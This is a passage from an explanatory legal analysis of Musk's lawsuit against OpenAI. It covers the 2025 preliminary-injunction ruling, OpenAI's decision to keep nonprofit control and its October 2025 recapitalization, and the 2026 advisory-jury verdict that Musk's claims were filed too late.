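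Encode gave two examples. OpenAI had promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, and Encode doubted that a company with investors to repay could legally do so. The nonprofit's board would also lose a power that Altman had described in a 2022 text message, to "cancel all equity if needed for safety". Encode concluded that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. OpenAI had warned investors that money might not mean much once AGI existed, so even a large payment might be worth little to the charity. In a press release, Encode (2024) quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying that the board would be giving up "its own reason" for existing.

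This is a stronger argument about the public interest than the one about tax deductions, because it concerns something the nonprofit could not buy back. Gonzalez Rogers did not mention it; she based her finding on the charter and left AI safety aside. The argument also could not have won the motion for Musk, since it is about duties OpenAI owed regardless of any promise to him, and he still had to show that he would probably win his own claim.

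### Musk's $97.375 billion offer

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board a letter on behalf of a group of investors, offering to buy all of OpenAI's assets for $97.375 billion. OpenAI asked the court to consider the letter, arguing that Musk could not claim that no one was allowed to transfer OpenAI's assets and then try to buy them himself. His lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant".

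Gonzalez Rogers wrote in footnote 10 that she did not need to consider Musk's offer because he had already failed to meet his burden, "although it does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". If the charity could sell all its assets to Musk for cash, then cash would seem to be adequate compensation for losing those assets. Musk's motion also asked the court to stop any transfer of OpenAI's material assets, not just to ensure a fair price. That weakens a possible defense of the bid, that an outsider's high price would protect the charity from insiders who wanted to pay less.

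The footnote is hard to reconcile with the main text, where the judge agreed that a conversion paid for with public money would cause irreparable harm. She did not explain the discrepancy, but she may have meant that the offer weakened Musk's claim that he himself would be harmed, without changing the harm to the public.

### Did a toss-up have to mean no injunction?

Under the ordinary Winter test, the result follows directly. A plaintiff must be likely to win, and one with an even chance is not.

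The question is harder under the Ninth Circuit's sliding scale, where "serious questions" on the merits can be enough for an injunction if harm is likely and the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff. A toss-up looks like a serious question, especially when the judge thinks it deserves an early trial. One of the issues Toberoff and Parkkinen had listed for Gonzalez Rogers to decide was whether serious questions justified an injunction "even in the absence of a likelihood of success". She set out the sliding scale at the start of her order. But on the trust claim, she wrote only that Musk had not shown a likelihood of success "sufficient to obtain an injunction", and she never expressly applied the serious-questions test.

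The best explanation is that the judge's other findings were too conditional to make up for the doubt about the merits. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* reads the order roughly this way. If there was no trust, there was no breach, no misuse of Musk's gifts and no good reason to make OpenAI wait. So the harm was only as probable as the trust, and an even chance was not enough to make it likely. She also did not find that the hardships tipped "sharply", only that they would "certainly" tip if a trust existed.

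The objection is that this counts the same doubt twice. In almost any lawsuit, the plaintiff suffers a legal wrong only if the claim is right. If a judge discounts harm and hardship because the merits are uncertain, a plaintiff who raises serious questions but hasn't shown a probable win can hardly ever get an injunction, and the sliding scale has no purpose. Courts are supposed to compare the harm of blocking a lawful restructuring with the harm of allowing an unlawful one. When the merits are a toss-up, the two mistakes are equally likely, so the decision should depend on which would do more harm. Gonzalez Rogers never made that comparison, because she gave no weight to the harm an injunction might do to OpenAI.

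The objection seems right about her reasoning, though she could still have reached the same result. Musk wanted to freeze transfers of any material asset held by any OpenAI company, which could have done great damage if he was wrong. The restructuring also still needed sign-off from the attorneys general, and Delaware's attorney general had told the court she was reviewing it and would seek an injunction herself if necessary. That made an unlawful conversion before trial less likely. A narrower request, covering only the nonprofit's control of the business until an early trial, would have been much harder to refuse.

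### Who won?

Most headlines reported a defeat for Musk, including Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, but some lawyers disagreed. NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) quoted Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School, who took the judge to mean that "there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence. Michael Dorff of UCLA went further, telling Garrison Lovely in *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* that the ruling was "a big win for Musk" because the claim had survived and a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly.

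Dorff also thought that OpenAI would struggle on the merits. A nonprofit is supposed to change its purpose only when the original one is defunct, he said, as when the March of Dimes took up new work after polio had been nearly eradicated. The purpose of developing safe AI for everyone's benefit was plainly not defunct, and control of OpenAI was an asset unusually well suited to pursuing it. This argument is close to Encode's, and both rest on the nonprofit's charter. It has little bearing on whether Musk's emails had created a trust, the question the judge had found too close to call.

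The pseudonymous essay is more cautious. It reads the favorable findings as statements about what would follow if Musk proved his case, not as a general verdict on turning charities into businesses, but agrees that OpenAI lost something when the claim went forward. Grundfest's summary is compatible with that, since "might well be" fairly describes a toss-up. Dorff's "big win" is harder to justify from the order alone. Musk had avoided dismissal and learned that the judge would decide the other parts of the test in his favor if he could prove a trust, but he had no better than an even chance of proving one, and OpenAI could keep restructuring in the meantime.

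## What the ruling did to the restructuring and to the case

The denial of a preliminary injunction left OpenAI free to continue its restructuring while the lawsuit went on. However, if a court later found a charitable trust, it might order the company to undo the change. Musk could have appealed the denial immediately, but he does not seem to have done so. OpenAI's April 2026 account of the case mentions no appeal between the denial and the October 2025 restructuring.

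### The offer of an early trial

At the end of her order, Gonzalez Rogers offered to try the trust claim in the fall of 2025, possibly with the related contract claims. All the other claims would have to wait. She did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028, and she offered the earlier trial because of the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred". A trial that early could have been almost as useful to Musk as an injunction, provided it ended before OpenAI finished restructuring.

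The two sides proposed a trial in December 2025, but on 4 April 2025 the judge split the claims into two phases, with the first to go before a jury in spring 2026. The trial opened on 27 April 2026. That was much sooner than 2027, but OpenAI had completed the restructuring six months earlier, so the trial came too late to block it as an injunction could have.

OpenAI first filed counterclaims against Musk in April 2025. It accused him of using bad-faith tactics to slow it down for his own benefit, and called his $97.375 billion offer a sham. The jury in 2026 did not rule on the counterclaims.

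### Why OpenAI changed its plan

The two attorneys general were reviewing the restructuring throughout. In December 2024, Kathleen Jennings of Delaware filed a brief in Musk's case, which took neither side, to tell the judge about her review and her power to go to court herself. Rob Bonta of California refused to join Musk's suit in April 2025, but this did not mean he approved OpenAI's plan, and he continued his own review.

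That same month, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to consider a brief, filed by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, which argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing the company. The brief came too late to affect the ruling on the injunction, and it was better evidence of what OpenAI had told its staff than of what the company had promised Musk.

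On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the business instead of giving it up as planned. The for-profit arm would still become a public benefit corporation, and investors would still get ordinary shares in place of capped profits. OpenAI said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. It did not credit Musk's lawsuit. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the suit would continue.

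OpenAI's explanation is plausible, because the attorneys general had more power over the plan than anyone else. Unlike Musk, they did not have to prove that his donations had created a trust. An objection from either state could also have cost OpenAI billions of dollars, even if OpenAI eventually won in court, because investors had set deadlines for the restructuring. Investors in the October 2024 round had given OpenAI two years. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, agreed in March 2025 to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

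It is harder to say how much the lawsuit and the public campaigns contributed. Not For Private Gain and a coalition of California charities had both urged the attorneys general to intervene, so the "civic leaders" probably included some of these campaigners. In Musk's suit, a federal judge had said that the public interest would favor an injunction if a trust existed, and had set a trial date that investors had to take into account. On 1 May, four days before the announcement, the judge also let more of Musk's claims go forward. But a change this large was probably under discussion well before then, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the lawsuit's influence. Most likely, the attorneys general forced the change, and the lawsuit made it riskier for OpenAI to resist them.

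### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 as a recapitalization, a reorganization of its share ownership. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation received about 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an analysis published by the University of Western Australia, puts Microsoft's stake at 27% and the combined stake of employees and other investors at 47%.

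OpenAI later told the court that both attorneys general had approved the deal. The documents themselves are more guarded. Jennings issued a "statement of no objection", and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. Neither endorsed the deal as the best one for the charity, and both attorneys general kept the right to watch over it. Their conditions largely overlap:

- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and can remove them.
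- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh the financial interests of shareholders.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Jennings also required that, within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the head of the safety committee, not sit on the company's board. Bonta got OpenAI to commit to staying in California.

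The second condition answers much of the objection in Encode's brief, which was that directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests. But it covers only safety and security, so directors must still balance the two on other matters. The conditions also depend on the Foundation's board being willing to overrule the company, and most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. According to the University of Western Australia analysis, the Foundation controls the company "in form", but in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

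Musk did not try to stop this version. OpenAI disclosed the coming deal in September 2025, and according to OpenAI, he neither asked for another injunction nor amended his complaint after it closed. His own nonprofit expert, David Schizer, testified that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but earlier restructurings. A second motion would have been harder to win, since the nonprofit now kept control and both states had finished their reviews. But because Musk let the deal go ahead, his case became mainly about what OpenAI had done years before.

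### The claims that reached trial

The ruling of 1 May 2025 removed the false advertising and fiduciary duty claims but let the fraud and unjust enrichment claims proceed alongside the trust claim. Unjust enrichment means unfairly keeping a benefit. In October 2025 the judge made Musk choose between that claim and one for breach of an implied contract, and he chose unjust enrichment.

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, which a judge may grant only if no important fact is in dispute. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in January 2026. She also let one claim against Microsoft proceed, that it had helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties, and dismissed two others. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that OpenAI called the suit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment.

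On the trust claim, OpenAI argued that Musk had donated for its general purposes. Musk said he had attached two terms, that OpenAI would be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit. The judge rejected the idea that a donor must ask for something beyond the charity's existing mission (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). She noted that a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust even though the hospital already does medical research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached his two terms.

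Musk now had much better evidence than in March 2025. OpenAI had handed over Brockman's private notes from the fall of 2017, written around the time he and Altman were assuring Musk they would keep the nonprofit. After a meeting on 6 November, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because if they became a benefit corporation three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk. The notes make the reassurances look less sincere, but they are weaker evidence that Musk's gifts came with terms, since someone can mislead a donor about their own plans without accepting a legal duty.

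To get to trial, Musk only needed enough evidence for a reasonable jury to side with him, and the judge had to read that evidence in his favor. A toss-up claim would normally pass that test, so the January ruling did not mean that the judge now thought he would probably win, which an injunction would have required.

### Musk's change of remedies

On 16 January 2026, Musk told the court that if he won, he wanted the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion, even though he was suing to protect the charity. His expert, Paul Wazzan, calculated the amount by multiplying the current value of OpenAI's for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, and then by the part of the nonprofit's value that Wazzan attributed to Musk's contributions.

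On 7 April, less than three weeks before the trial, he replaced it. He now wanted OpenAI's and Microsoft's gains returned to the nonprofit, Altman removed from its board, and both Altman and Brockman removed as officers. He also asked the judge to undo the October 2025 recapitalization and to supervise OpenAI's future product releases, fundraising and corporate deals.

OpenAI called this a "legal ambush" and argued that California law allows only directors, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general to seek a director's removal. It also pointed out that Musk's other lead lawyer, Steven Molo, had told the judge in March that the attorneys general's role had "nothing to do with the issues in the case". OpenAI's complaint about timing was strong, because Musk had let the recapitalization close without objection, kept evidence about it to a minimum, and then made undoing it his most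 important request. OpenAI's argument that the attorneys general's approval answered Musk's original concern was weaker, since their consent could not settle whether OpenAI had broken a promise to a donor.

Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April, two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained, as did the related claim against Microsoft. Brockman's notes had been most directly useful for the fraud claims, which required Musk to prove an intention to deceive.

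### The trial and the verdict

Gonzalez Rogers heard the case with a nine-person advisory jury, whose verdict she could adopt or reject. The Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026) reported that she split the case into a liability phase and a remedies phase. Musk testified over three days and told the jurors that "it's not OK to steal a charity". According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not control it.

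The judge kept AI safety largely out of the trial. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), she repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on it and would not let the lawyers answer jurors' questions about it. She said the case was about an alleged breach of charitable trust, and that a trial over whether AI damages humanity "is not this trial".

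On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims from the bench, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. The verdict form, as described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it, so Law360 overstated the result when it wrote that the jury had "cleared" OpenAI of breaching one.

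### The three-year limit

The statutes of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw's account of the verdict. Each period began when he learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the trust claim was too late if that happened before August 2021.

Plenty of evidence conflicted with Musk's claim that he discovered the problem only later. He testified before the trial that in 2017 he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled". Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft", which is particularly hard to reconcile with his claim.

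Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually, and that he understood the full extent of the change only after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, a deal signed in January 2023. The record partly supported him. In the 2019 draft, Altman wrote that investors "should never expect a profit", and there is no evidence that he told Musk how high the cap on profits was, or told him that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit arm. The jury had to decide whether someone who knew as much as Musk did should have found out the rest, and it evidently decided that he should have.

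The March 2025 order does not mention the time limit. Musk was then asking the court to stop a conversion that had not yet happened, and a claim about a future breach can hardly be too late. The limit also depended on what Musk knew and when, which the judge could not easily settle before Musk testified. Even in its October 2025 motion, OpenAI challenged the trust claim only on standing and on whether a trust existed, and raised the time limit against other claims. Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence about Musk's knowledge too disputed to dismiss the fraud claim as too late.

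By the time of the trial, most of the alleged breach had already happened. Musk's case centered on the transfer of the nonprofit's technology and staff to the for-profit arm and on the Microsoft deals, which began in 2019. A claim aimed only at the October 2025 recapitalization could not have been filed too late, but Musk would have had to explain why a deal that kept the nonprofit in control was a breach.

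### The appeal and OpenAI's position afterwards

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the trial on the antitrust claims. The two plans may conflict, because a federal appeals court normally waits until the trial court has resolved every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

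The appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, including findings about when Musk knew enough to sue. He would have a better chance with a point of law, for example that each new deal with Microsoft was a separate breach with its own three-year deadline for suing.

OpenAI kept its new structure. At the time of the verdict, it was worth about $852 billion, making the Foundation's stake worth roughly $200 billion. The company was preparing to go public at the end of 2026, which would make the restructuring even harder to undo.
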